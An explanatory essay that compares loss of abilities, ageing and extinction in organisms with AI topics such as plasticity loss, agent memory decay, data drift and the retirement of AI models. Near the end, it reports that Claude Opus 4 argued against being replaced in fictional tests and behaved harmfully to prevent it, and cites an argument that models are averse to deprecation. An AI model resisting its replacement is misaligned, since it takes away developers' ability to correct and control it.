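An unused ability eventually can't be recovered, because selection no longer removes mutations that break the genes it needs. If an ability needs 20 genes that have no other function, and mutations break each of them once in 100,000 births, the chance that all 20 still work halves about every 3,500 generations. Some genes last much longer. In *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes*, Brownstein, Policarpo and colleagues (2025) studied a family of North American fish that colonised caves and lost their eyes at least four times. They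 infer from the fish's broken genes that the genes for vision decayed over millions of years.

Breaking a gene is much easier than repairing it. In *E. coli*, any given DNA letter mutates about once in two billion generations, while mutations destroyed the ancestor's ability to use ribose more than 100,000 times as often. Cooper's team sequenced eleven ribose mutants, one from each of eleven populations, and found that all were missing stretches of DNA that no single-letter mutation could restore. Free-living bacteria can sometimes acquire a replacement gene from another cell, but bacteria sealed inside an insect rarely meet a suitable donor.

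A neural network's weights, by contrast, don't deteriorate between training runs. Restoring a saved version recovers every lost ability but discards everything the model has learned since. Brief retraining may recover the old knowledge and keep most of the new, but it becomes less useful if the developer keeps fine-tuning the same model on new material, because each round can add to the slow loss of individual facts.

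## Ageing in organisms and in AI systems

Populations lose abilities over many generations, but most animals also lose abilities as they age, even ones they still need. They run more slowly, heal less well and may stop breeding. Senescence is a rise in the risk of death, or a fall in fertility, that comes with age and is caused by internal deterioration. It seems that selection should prevent this, because an animal that stayed healthy would leave more offspring.

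Most theories now treat senescence as a by-product of evolution, as Mc Auley explains in *The evolution of ageing* (2024). In the 19th century the German biologist August Weismann proposed that old animals die to free resources for the young. But an animal that lived longer than its neighbours would usually leave more offspring, so selection would favour longer lives.

Death doesn't always involve senescence. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that human death rates rise exponentially with age. William Makeham added a constant in 1860 for deaths that are equally likely at any age, which gives

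μ(x) = c + ae^(bx),

where μ(x) is the death rate at age x. In human adults the exponential part doubles about every eight years, so it is 32 times as high at 80 as at 40. Only this part reflects senescence. If 20% of the animals in a population die each year whatever their age, hardly any of them grow old, but they don't senesce.

### Why selection permits senescence

With a 20% yearly risk of death, 11% of individuals reach age 10 and 1% reach age 20. If each survivor leaves 0.25 offspring on average every birthday, the population stays the same size. A mutation that killed its carriers right after their tenth birthday would then reduce their expected offspring by 11%. The reduction would be 1% if it killed them right after their twentieth birthday, and about one offspring in 70,000 if it killed them right after their fiftieth. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, selection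 could hardly act against a mutation that killed at 50, and whether it spread would depend on genetic drift.

J.B.S. Haldane noticed in 1941 that selection weakens with age after maturity, according to *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*. In 1952 the British biologist Peter Medawar developed this into the theory of mutation accumulation, which says that harmful mutations that act late in life build up over generations because selection removes them slowly.

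A rough calculation shows how this could produce a curve like Gompertz's. If a harmful mutation arises in a fraction u of births and lowers fitness by s, selection and new mutations balance when about u/s of the population carries it. Let the mutation add a small amount d to the risk of death at age x. In the population above, its fitness cost is d × 0.8ˣ, so about u/(d × 0.8ˣ) of the population carries it. The average risk at that age therefore rises by

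d × u/(d × 0.8ˣ) = u × 1.25ˣ.

The added risk grows by 25% with each year of age, whatever the size of d. If such mutations arise in one birth in 1,000 for each year of age, they add about 1 percentage point to the yearly risk at age 10 and 9 points at age 20. (The rising risk also leaves fewer survivors, which weakens selection further, but the calculation leaves this out.)

The mutations in Medawar's theory pass from parents to offspring and build up in a population, unlike those that build up in an animal's cells during its life. As evidence against the theory, Mc Auley cites mice with artificially high mutation rates, some of which lived about as long as usual. But such experiments mainly test whether damage to cells causes ageing, which is a different question.

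The American biologist George Williams argued in 1957 that selection can actively favour a mutation that causes ageing if it also helps earlier in life. This is again antagonistic pleiotropy, between youth and old age. In the example population, animals have 20% of their expected offspring on their first birthday. A mutation that raised births at that age by a tenth would add 2% to expected lifetime offspring. Even if it killed every carrier right after the twentieth birthday, carriers would still have about 0.8% more expected offspring than non-carriers, and the mutation would tend to spread.

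In 1966 the British biologist W.D. Hamilton gave the argument a general form. The strength of selection against dying at age x depends on the offspring that an individual could still have:

S(x) = Σ l(y)m(y)e^(−ry), summed over all ages y after x.

Here l(y) is the chance of surviving to age y, m(y) is the average number of offspring at that age, and r is the population's growth rate. The factor e^(−ry) gives late offspring less weight in a growing population, because they join a larger population and make up a smaller share of it. S(x) stays constant until an animal starts to breed, since all its offspring lie ahead. It then falls, reaching zero at the last age of reproduction. (Selection can continue beyond that age in species where older relatives help to raise the young, as human grandmothers do.)

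According to Thomas Kirkwood's disposable soma theory, from 1977, an animal can use energy either to reproduce or to repair its soma, which is the whole body apart from the eggs, the sperm and the cells that produce them. If a predator will probably eat the animal within ten years, the energy needed to make its body last for centuries would be better used on reproduction. Selection should therefore favour enough repair to keep the animal in good condition for as long as it is likely to live, but no more.

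The three theories are compatible. Medawar's requires only that late harm escapes selection, whereas Williams's and Kirkwood's require an early benefit that outweighs it.

### Whether a dangerous environment speeds up ageing

Williams also predicted that animals with high adult death rates would evolve to senesce faster. Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown show in *Evolutionary Ecology of Senescence and a Reassessment of Williams’ ‘Extrinsic Mortality’ Hypothesis* that extra deaths don't have this effect by themselves if they are equally likely at every age, even though fewer animals then live long enough for late harm to matter.

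Suppose the yearly risk in the example falls from 20% to 5% and nothing else changes. Then 60% of individuals reach age 10 instead of 11%. But the population also grows by 19% a year, so an offspring born ten years from now will make up only 18% as large a share of the population as one born today. Multiplying 60% by 18% gives 11% again. The two effects cancel exactly, whatever the change in risk. The intuitive reason, given in *Interaction Mortality*, is that a danger affecting every type of individual equally doesn't improve any type's chances relative to the others.

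No population grows by 19% a year for long, so the result depends on what stops the growth. If crowding raises the death rate equally at all ages until it is back at 20%, surviving beyond age 10 matters as little as before. If crowding instead reduces births or the survival of the young, adults keep their 5% risk of death, and an animal that dies right after its tenth birthday now loses 60% of its expected offspring. In that case, a safer environment favours slower ageing, as Williams expected.

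De Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, modelled ten kinds of population regulation. They found that a more dangerous environment favours faster lives when crowding harms the young, as Williams predicted, but slower lives when crowding reduces the survival of older individuals.

This may be one reason why the evidence for Williams's prediction is mixed, as Paul Williams, Day and colleagues noted in *The shaping of senescence in the wild* (2006). Birds and bats live much longer than ground-living animals of the same size, and poisonous amphibians live longer than harmless ones. Moorad and colleagues point out that Hamilton's theory covers these cases if flight and poison protect adults more than the young. In most such comparisons, however, biologists assumed that predation differed rather than measuring it.

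### Tests in flies, fish and people

The most direct way to test the theories is to change the age at which animals reproduce. In separate experiments published in 1984, Michael Rose and Leo Luckinbill's team bred fruit flies from eggs laid by older females. A fly that died or became infertile early left no descendants, so selection acted on late life much more strongly than usual. The flies evolved to live longer and lay fewer eggs when young. Longer life fits all three theories, but the drop in early fertility points to the kind of trade-off Williams and Kirkwood described.

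Moorad and colleagues discuss another experiment on fruit flies, in which researchers killed adults at either a high or a low rate while keeping population density constant. After 50 generations, lifespans in the two groups differed by 7%. The researchers killed adults but not larvae, so the deaths were not equally likely at all ages, and the result is consistent with the mathematical proof.

Guppies in Trinidad don't fit Williams's prediction. Below certain waterfalls they live with fish that often eat adult guppies, while above the falls their only predator is a fish that occasionally eats small ones. Reznick, Bryant and Holmes (2005), in *The Evolution of Senescence and Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, compared four populations from two river systems. They used the second lab-born generation so that differences would be inherited rather than caused by the fishes'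 own encounters with predators.

Guppies from the dangerous waters matured earlier and had more young, as expected. But they had lower death rates throughout their lives and kept breeding until a later age. The time they lived after their last litter was no different, which makes sense because guppies don't care for their young, so selection wouldn't favour extending it.

One possible explanation for the longer lives is that predators mainly catch fish in poor condition, which favours the evolution of bodies that stay in good condition. Predators also thin out the population, which changes the effects of crowding.

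Researchers can look for antagonistic pleiotropy in human DNA. Long and Zhang (2023), in *Evidence for the role of selection for reproductively advantageous alleles*, used data on 276,406 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They examined 583 genetic variants linked to reproductive traits, such as age at first birth or at menopause, and estimated how each affects the chance of surviving to 76. Of the 123 variants with a clear effect, 98 were antagonistic: the version linked to more or earlier reproduction was also linked to a shorter life. For the other 25, that version was linked to a longer life. In comparable sets of random variants, the two patterns were about equally common.

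The overall effect is modest. Among the third of participants with the strongest genetic tendency towards an early first birth, about 80.0% survive to 76, compared with 83.9% of the third with the weakest. The variants have become more common even as life expectancy has risen. Zhang told The New York Times (2023) that each variant has only a tiny influence, whereas food and medicine have improved drastically.

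The same pattern held among people with equal numbers of children, so having children doesn't fully explain it. But a variant linked to early parenthood could also shorten life through habits such as smoking, and that would not be senescence. *Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases* (Xiang, Tanwar and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about ageing. It found that genetic variants for a later first period or first childbirth were associated with less frailty and with lower risks of heart disease, type 2 diabetes and late-onset Alzheimer's disease.

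Some individual genes also fit the theory. *APOE-ε4* raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and shortens life. Mc Auley describes a study of 795 women of the Tsimane, a people who live by foraging and small-scale farming. Women with two copies of *APOE-ε4* had more children than the others.

### Animals that hardly age

Some animals show little sign of senescence. A naked mole rat's risk of death hardly rises with age. In one study of 52 species of turtles and tortoises in zoos, about three quarters aged slowly or negligibly. Mc Auley considers such cases a puzzle for the classical theories, but he also cites a mathematical analysis according to which biologists have greatly underestimated how much mortality rises with age in these species.

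Hamilton's formula allows very slow ageing. S(x) can't rise after breeding starts, but it may fall slowly if adults are safe and keep breeding. In a stable population with constant fertility that loses 1% of its adults a year, S(x) is still 60% of its starting value after 50 years of adulthood. Long-lasting repair could then be worth the energy. Predicting how fast a particular species ages also requires knowing which mutations arise and how much energy repair uses, neither of which S(x) includes.

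### What people mean by ageing in AI

Answering questions doesn't change a language model's weights, so the model is the same at the millionth question as at the first. Storage devices can fail, but a company can compare copies of the weights and replace any that are damaged. When people say that an AI system is ageing, they usually mean one of four other things.

| What people call ageing | What changes | Do the stored weights change? | What can restore the ability |
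|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware wear | Batteries, sensors and chips | No, apart from memory errors | New parts |
| Loss of plasticity | The network's ability to learn | Yes, through training | An earlier copy, or resetting idle parts of the network |
| Decay of an agent's memory | The agent's notes and records | No | Better notes or searches |
| Data or concept drift | The world | No | Training on new data |

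### Worn hardware

Robots' bodies wear out. Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026), in *Machines that know they are aging*, describe an underwater robot that has inspected pipelines for two years. Its battery holds less charge, its depth sensors have drifted and its processor runs hot, yet its software plans missions as if everything were new. Solar panels on spacecraft lose about 20% to 40% of their output to radiation within ten years. Chin and colleagues propose software that estimates the condition of each part and chooses simpler plans as the hardware declines, but they haven't tested it on a real machine.

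Wear in a robot is the closest match to ageing in a body, because both involve physical damage. Animals can repair a great deal of their damage, and evolutionary theories of ageing explain why selection hasn't favoured even more repair, not why the damage occurs. How well a robot resists wear depends instead on its designers' knowledge and budget, and its owner can load the same software onto a new robot.

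### Networks that stop learning

Long training can make a network worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old knowledge. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long series of tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. Later tasks were no harder, but by the 2,000th the networks did little better than a linear network, a much simpler kind, and with some settings they did worse.

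Learning also suffered when the old data remained available. In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of image, then 10, and so on up to 100, always training on all the kinds introduced so far. The earlier training helped at first, but by the end the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100. In a third experiment, a simulated ant-like robot improved at walking for about 3 million steps and then got worse until it failed every time, although its surroundings never changed.

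Part of the cause is that some of a network's units stop responding. Suppose a unit receives an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs x + b if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If training on one task pushes b down to −2, the unit outputs 0 for every input. A small change in b then makes no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent can't raise b again. Dohare and colleagues also found that weights grew larger and units became more alike.

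Their remedy, continual backpropagation, finds the least useful units and resets them. It keeps a running score u for each unit and updates it at every training step:

new u = 0.99 × old u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|,

where h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the total size of its outgoing connections. A unit with a low score receives new random incoming weights, while its outgoing weights become zero so that the change doesn't disrupt what the network already does. The method then protects the unit from another reset until it has had time to learn. In one experiment it replaced about one unit per 200 updates in a layer of 512, and the loss of plasticity disappeared.

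Dohare and colleagues describe this as a form of variation and selection among units. The process has both, but new units start from random weights and inherit nothing from the useful ones, so it lacks the heredity that Lewontin's conditions require.

Simpler remedies also work in some cases. A penalty on large weights let networks keep improving over at least 5,000 of the picture tasks. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) keeps units about equally active and reports better results than earlier methods on Dohare's benchmarks. *NeuMoSync* (2026) changes the network's architecture. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that the problem is less serious when tasks change gradually instead of abruptly.

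Language models can lose plasticity too. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each before moving to the next. At intervals, they made a copy of the model and measured how quickly it learned Vietnamese. Training on other languages helped at first, especially in the larger models, but eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. This started after about

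T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters (not counting those that represent individual tokens).

A model ten times as large can therefore train on about 6.7 times as much text before its plasticity declines. If developers increase size and training data in the same proportion, larger models will reach that point earlier in their training. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens. Some models of roughly that size have trained on more, so some models in use may already have lost a little plasticity. But this estimate extrapolates far beyond the models in the experiment, and the measured effects were small.

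Three smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so the loss doesn't require abrupt changes. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured idle units, weight size and unusual patterns of attention, but none of these fully explained the loss. It occurs within a single network during training and doesn't depend on a population in which selection weakens with age.

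### Agents whose memory decays

An agent that works for weeks usually keeps notes outside its weights, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a benchmark called AgingBench to measure how reliable such agents remain. They tested ten memory systems and six language models in over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. The agents recorded simulated conversations on subjects such as household budgets and software projects, and then answered questions about them. Zhu and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms of decline:

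- **Compression:** The agent shortens or rewrites its notes and drops a detail that it later needs.
- **Interference:** The fact is still in the notes, but similar entries crowd it out.
- **Revision:** A fact has changed, but the agent gives an old version.
- **Maintenance:** Someone replaces the model that keeps the notes or moves them to another system, and information disappears.

The table shows results after 50 sessions for six memory systems that use OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Lower numbers are better.

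| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old version | Extra facts lost after a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG: stores everything and searches it | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| MemoryOS: turns conversations into entries and searches them | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0 points |
| SimpleMem: also stores and searches entries | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0 points |
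| Self-managed: the model writes its own notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Summarize: the model keeps a summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
| Consolidating: the model repeatedly rewrites its notes | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |

Systems that store everything can't lose a fact, but they may fail to find it or may return an outdated version. The consolidating system was best at tracking changes but lost nearly all the facts that the researchers checked.

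A stronger language model improves only the parts of a memory system that the model itself handles. With GPT-6 Luna instead of the older GPT-4o mini, the share of facts missing from self-managed notes fell from 76% to 9%. In naive RAG, interference lowered accuracy by 37 points with either model, because the search method decides which passages the model sees. Switching to a newer model partway through can also cause a memory to lose more facts. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5 at session 30, the share of stored facts the memory kept was 64 percentage points lower than without the switch.

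Zhu and colleagues identified the causes of failure by asking the same questions under easier conditions. For example, an agent might answer 50% of questions correctly by itself, 70% when it receives the relevant notes, and 95% when it receives the relevant parts of the original conversations. Poor searching would then account for 20 percentage points of the error, poor note-taking for 25, and poor use of the information for the last 5.

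Agents were less accurate when they had to use a fact without being asked about it directly, for example when drafting an email to the user's gym. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, so users might not notice the problem.

These failures depend on how much the agent has recorded and on what people do to its notes, not on time. An agent that did nothing for a year would remember as much at the end as at the beginning. If the original conversations still exist, an engineer can rebuild the notes from them.

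*Redundancy-as-Masking* (Yaman Kayadibi, 2025) uses the word "aging" even more loosely. In a 25-day test, ChatGPT kept count of numbered experiments within one continuing conversation but lost count when each session began in a new one. The paper's "Artificial Age Score" rose in the new conversations. A simpler explanation than ageing is that ChatGPT no longer had the earlier text. A failure caused by the passage of time should have appeared in the continuing conversation too.

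### A fixed model in a changing world

Most AI models keep the same weights after release while the world changes. Engineers call it data drift when a model starts to receive different inputs, and concept drift when the right answers to the same inputs change.

Data drift is a change in the mix of inputs a system receives. Suppose a spam filter correctly classifies 95% of English messages and 70% of French ones. If 90% of messages are in English and the rest are in French, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. If the company expands and only 40% are in English, accuracy falls to 80%, although the filter is as good at each language as before. Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for a given input. For example, the correct answer to "Who is the president?" changes when a country elects a new president.

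A model affected by drift would still get the same score on its original test, whereas a senescent gazelle runs more slowly over the same ground. Drift is closer to a change in climate, which can make a population less well suited to its surroundings even if no individual senesces.

According to Dohare and colleagues, training a model further on new data is usually ineffective against drift with current methods, because the new data has either too much influence or too little. Developers have more often discarded the old network and trained a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Loss of plasticity therefore makes drift harder to deal with, although the two have different causes.

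### What the evolutionary theories can still suggest

By Medawar's reasoning, the faults that remain in AI agents may be those that appear only after long use. Zhu and colleagues note that developers still mostly evaluate long-running agents as if they were new. If a developer chooses between memory systems after ten sessions, a fault that appears at session 50 does not affect the choice. Like natural selection, this kind of selection neglects late harm, but it would explain only why a fault persists, not how it arises. Nobody has yet shown that memory systems that do best in short tests decay faster than others.

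Williams's theory is a reason to check whether methods that help early in training do harm later. Dohare and colleagues found that Adam, dropout and normalization, three popular training techniques, made the loss of plasticity worse. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite evidence that stronger limits on weight size make a language model worse at first but better at learning later. These trade-offs resemble antagonistic pleiotropy, but developers can look for them in advance by training for longer before they choose a method.

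Gompertz's law helps distinguish ageing from a constant risk of failure. If agents each have a 1% chance of ruining their project in every session, about 39% will have failed after 50 sessions. These agents aren't ageing, because the survivors are as reliable as new ones. To show that agents are ageing, researchers need to find that the failure rate among those still working rises with age. Replacing agents on a fixed schedule makes sense only if their failure rate rises in this way.

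## Extinction of species and retirement of AI models

Individuals senesce, but lineages also end, sometimes while all their members are in good health. A species goes extinct when its last member dies, which only requires deaths to outnumber births for long enough.

### Chance and the extinction vortex

Suppose animals give birth at a rate b and die at a lower rate d, so that the population grows on average. Let q be the probability that one animal's line of descent eventually dies out. The next event in the line is either a death, which ends it, or a birth, after which two lines have to die out instead of one. Therefore

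q = (d + bq²)/(b + d),

which gives q = d/b. If births are 10% more frequent than deaths, a line that starts from one animal dies out 91% of the time. A population of ten dies out 39% of the time, because all ten lines have to end, and a population of 100 only 0.007% of the time.

These figures assume that chance affects each animal independently. A drought affects all of them together, so a large population gives less protection against it. *Stochastic extinction* (Tremblay, 2026) distinguishes such environmental fluctuations from the "demographic accidents" of individual births and deaths.

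When a population becomes small, its growth rate may also fall, because some animals can't find mates and others breed with close relatives. The population then shrinks further, which makes both problems worse. This feedback is called an extinction vortex, and mutational meltdown is one form of it. *Scaling the extinction vortex* (Williams, McRae and colleagues, 2021) analysed 35 local populations of birds, mammals and reptiles that biologists had monitored until no animals were left. Numbers fell faster and fluctuated more as extinction approached, especially in small-bodied species. This is consistent with a vortex, but the sample contains only populations that died out, so we would expect some bad final years even without one.

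### Change that outruns adaptation

Large populations can die out when their surroundings change faster than they can adapt. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, model the fastest change a population can survive. In a simple version of such a model, the best value of some trait moves by k each generation, and the population's average follows at a distance L. Selection moves the average by GL/V per generation, where G is the heritable variance of the trait and V is larger when the environment tolerates bigger deviations. The lag therefore settles at L = kV/G, and it lowers the population's growth rate by L²/(2V). If r is the growth rate without any lag, the fastest survivable change is

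k = G√(2r/V).

The limit is about 0.07 standard deviations per generation when the trait is measured in standard deviations and G = 0.3, V = 20 and r = 0.5. In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, the median rate of change was 0.056 standard deviations per generation, and the median time to extinction was 141 generations. Long-term survival was common only where the environment changed slowly. A population that fails to keep up may still be as well adapted to its earlier environment as it ever was.

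### Evolutionary suicide

Selection can also favour traits that destroy the population, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. Some soil microbes release enzymes that break down dead matter outside the cell, where any neighbour can absorb the food. In *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, a mutant that spends a share φ of its resources on enzymes grows at a rate of

(1 − φ)F − m,

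where F is the growth that the shared food supports and m is the death rate. F depends on what the other cells release, so a mutant that spends less always grows faster. For example, if F is 0.125 and m is 0.1, cells that spend 20% just replace themselves, while a mutant that spends 10% grows by 1.25% per unit of time. As such mutants take over, there is less food for everyone, and a large population in an isolated patch eventually dies out. In a small population, drift sometimes saves the enzyme producers.

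Something similar happens in the laboratory with *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose starving cells gather to form spores. Cheating strains produce few spores by themselves but more than their share in mixed groups. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes experiments in which cheaters spread quickly and sometimes caused populations to crash or even go extinct.

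Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. In *Approaches to Macroevolution*, the palaeontologist David Jablonski lists possible cases where selection on individuals raises a species' risk of extinction, including self-fertilisation in plants and large body size in mammals.

### An extinction that researchers could replay

Biologists can rarely test why a lineage died out, but Lenski's frozen bacteria made one test possible. After some cells evolved the ability to use citrate, a lineage without that ability lived beside them for more than 10,000 generations, feeding partly on substances that the citrate users released. That lineage died out between generations 43,500 and 44,000. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (2015), Turner, Blount and Lenski suspected that the citrate users had become better competitors.

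Researchers thawed samples from generations 40,000 and 43,500 and let each evolve again for 500 generations in 20 separate cultures. The lineage that had gone extinct survived in all 40 cultures. When the researchers added about 3,000 of its cells per millilitre to citrate users from after the extinction, its numbers grew roughly a thousandfold in a week.

Random fluctuations in cell numbers can't explain the extinction either, because the lineage should have had many thousands of cells even just after each daily transfer. The team infers that something briefly went wrong with the experimental conditions. The lineage survived all twenty replays from the later sample, which is still compatible with an extinction risk of up to about 14% per replay. But the lineage's return is strong evidence that it hadn't become an inferior competitor.

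### Whether older lineages are safer

The risk of extinction might rise as a lineage gets older, as the risk of death does in most animals. In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen found that it hardly does. He used the durations of 25,000 taxonomic groups, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. If the risk within a group of similar organisms is constant at q per million years, the share of lineages that last at least t million years is

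e^(−qt).

With q = 0.2, 37% of lineages last five million years, and 37% of those last another five.

Van Valen's explanation was the Red Queen hypothesis, named after a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Species compete for limited resources, so an improvement in one makes conditions worse for others, and new rivals keep appearing. Lineages therefore keep adapting without becoming any less likely to go extinct.

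Later tests of whether extinction risk stays constant with a species' age have had mixed results. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, found a constant risk for species in the six largest orders of fossil mammals. Among humans and their extinct relatives, the risk seems to rise with a species' age, but the data are sparse and researchers may have named too many species.

Among marine animals, older genera (groups of related species) survive better than younger ones. This can happen without any genus becoming tougher, because the fragile ones tend to die out first. Suppose half of all genera are fragile and half are tough, and each crisis kills 50% of the fragile ones and 10% of the tough ones. The first crisis kills 30% of the genera, the second kills 24% of those left, and the third kills 19% of those still left.

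*Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) builds a model on this idea. Each genus has a fixed toughness, and whether it survives a crisis depends on that toughness and on luck. The model's survival rates correlated at 0.95 with those in the fossil record, and letting toughness change with age barely improved the fit.

In some crises, older lineages were more likely to go extinct. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports that age did not affect insect lineages' risk of extinction in stable periods, but that older lineages faced a higher risk during the extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* reports a similar pattern for dinosaurs during their final decline.

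The ages of lineages are weak evidence for or against the Red Queen hypothesis. Accidents that happened at a steady rate would also produce a constant risk of extinction. Johnson (2025) points out in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory* that the hypothesis is even compatible with a higher risk for young species, for instance because they live in smaller areas.

### Bad genes or bad luck

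The palaeontologist David Raup asked in a 1991 book whether species die out because of bad genes or bad luck. He compared the second possibility to a "field of bullets", in which survival has nothing to do with a species' traits. Tremblay notes that this describes which species die, not why they die. For example, an asteroid follows the laws of physics but can still kill species regardless of their traits.

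Extinctions are rarely that random. Jablonski and others found that in ordinary times, widespread groups survive better than those confined to small areas. *Selectivity of mass extinctions* reports that a wide range also helped in at least some mass extinctions, but much less. According to *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*, the traits that affect survival also differ more between groups in mass extinctions than in ordinary times. Traits that helped a lineage survive for millions of years may therefore not protect it in a mass extinction.

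In the model by Tikhonov and colleagues, about 57% of extinctions were of genera tough enough to survive with average luck. Some of this "luck" is biological, because survival depends on different traits in different crises, and the model combines those traits into one number.

Even where extinction is selective, the traits that help a species survive needn't be capabilities. Living on three continents protects a snail species from a local disaster without making the snails better at anything. A species' extinction is therefore weak evidence that its abilities had declined.

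### Why companies retire AI models

When a company retires an AI model, it stops running the model for users. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this often since 2025. Some models stay available longer through an API, the interface that lets other companies' software use them.

| Model | Withdrawal | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | From ChatGPT in August 2025 and again on 13 February 2026 | Back within 24 hours the first time; two versions due to stay in the API until 14 January 2027 |
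| Claude Opus 3 (Anthropic) | 5 January 2026 | Paying users, and developers on request |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 15 June 2026 | None through Anthropic's API |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | From ChatGPT on 13 February 2026; from the API on 11 December 2026, as planned | Possibly dedicated capacity for some developers |

Companies retire AI models mainly because of cost. Anthropic explains in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Other models had improved, much as rival species do in Van Valen's account, while GPT-4o hadn't become worse at anything.

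But the risk of retirement depends strongly on age. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight models retired in 2026. Counting from the dates in their names, all lasted at least 12 months, and six lasted between 12 and 16. The average was about 16 months. If the risk had been constant and the average lifespan the same, the chance of all eight lasting a year would have been about one in 400. Anthropic plans retirements in advance and currently promises most new models at least a year of service, whereas no species has a guaranteed minimum.

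Retiring one model can also remove many others. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions of that model. The biological equivalent is coextinction, as when a parasite dies out with its only host.

Some people object to retirement for the models' own sake. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to it. Anthropic reports that in tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and behaved harmfully when it had no other way to prevent its replacement. Selection explains why animals avoid death, but Opus 4 had no ancestors that survived by resisting retirement. It more likely learned the behaviour from human writing.

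Selection could more plausibly act through users' attachment to a model. For example, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in 2025 after paying customers complained, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

### Whether retired models are extinct

A retired model is usually more like a seed in storage than an extinct species, because anyone with its weights and suitable computers can run it exactly as before. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi reports having seen nothing comparable from other AI companies. OpenAI's retirement policy contains no such promise. In October 2026 a supporter of GPT-4o proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*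 (2026) from the Chinese outlet 量子位.

Retired models can also leave descendants. OpenAI used feedback about GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Developers can train a new model on an old one's answers, a method called distillation, or reuse its training data. The closest biological parallel is pseudoextinction, in which a species disappears from the record because it has evolved into another. But a distilled model can lose rare abilities, as in model collapse, because it learns from a finite sample of the old model's answers.

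A model is extinct only when nobody has a usable copy of its weights or can reconstruct them. Several copies protect well against independent accidents. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. But if one company owns them all and has a 1% chance of closing and deleting its files, the risk is about 10,000 times as high. Similarly, a drought threatens a species more than unrelated individual deaths do, because it can kill many members at once. Models that anyone can download are safer in this respect, because their copies have many owners.

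A capability would be extinct only if no running or stored system had it and nobody could train a new one to have it, for instance because the data were gone. Most capabilities survive the retirement of a model because its successors share them. The exceptions are likely to be rare skills. For example, an old model might be the last that can use a dying language well, if someone has since deleted the recordings it was trained on. Retirement also makes such losses harder to detect because, as Anthropic acknowledges, researchers lose access to the old models.
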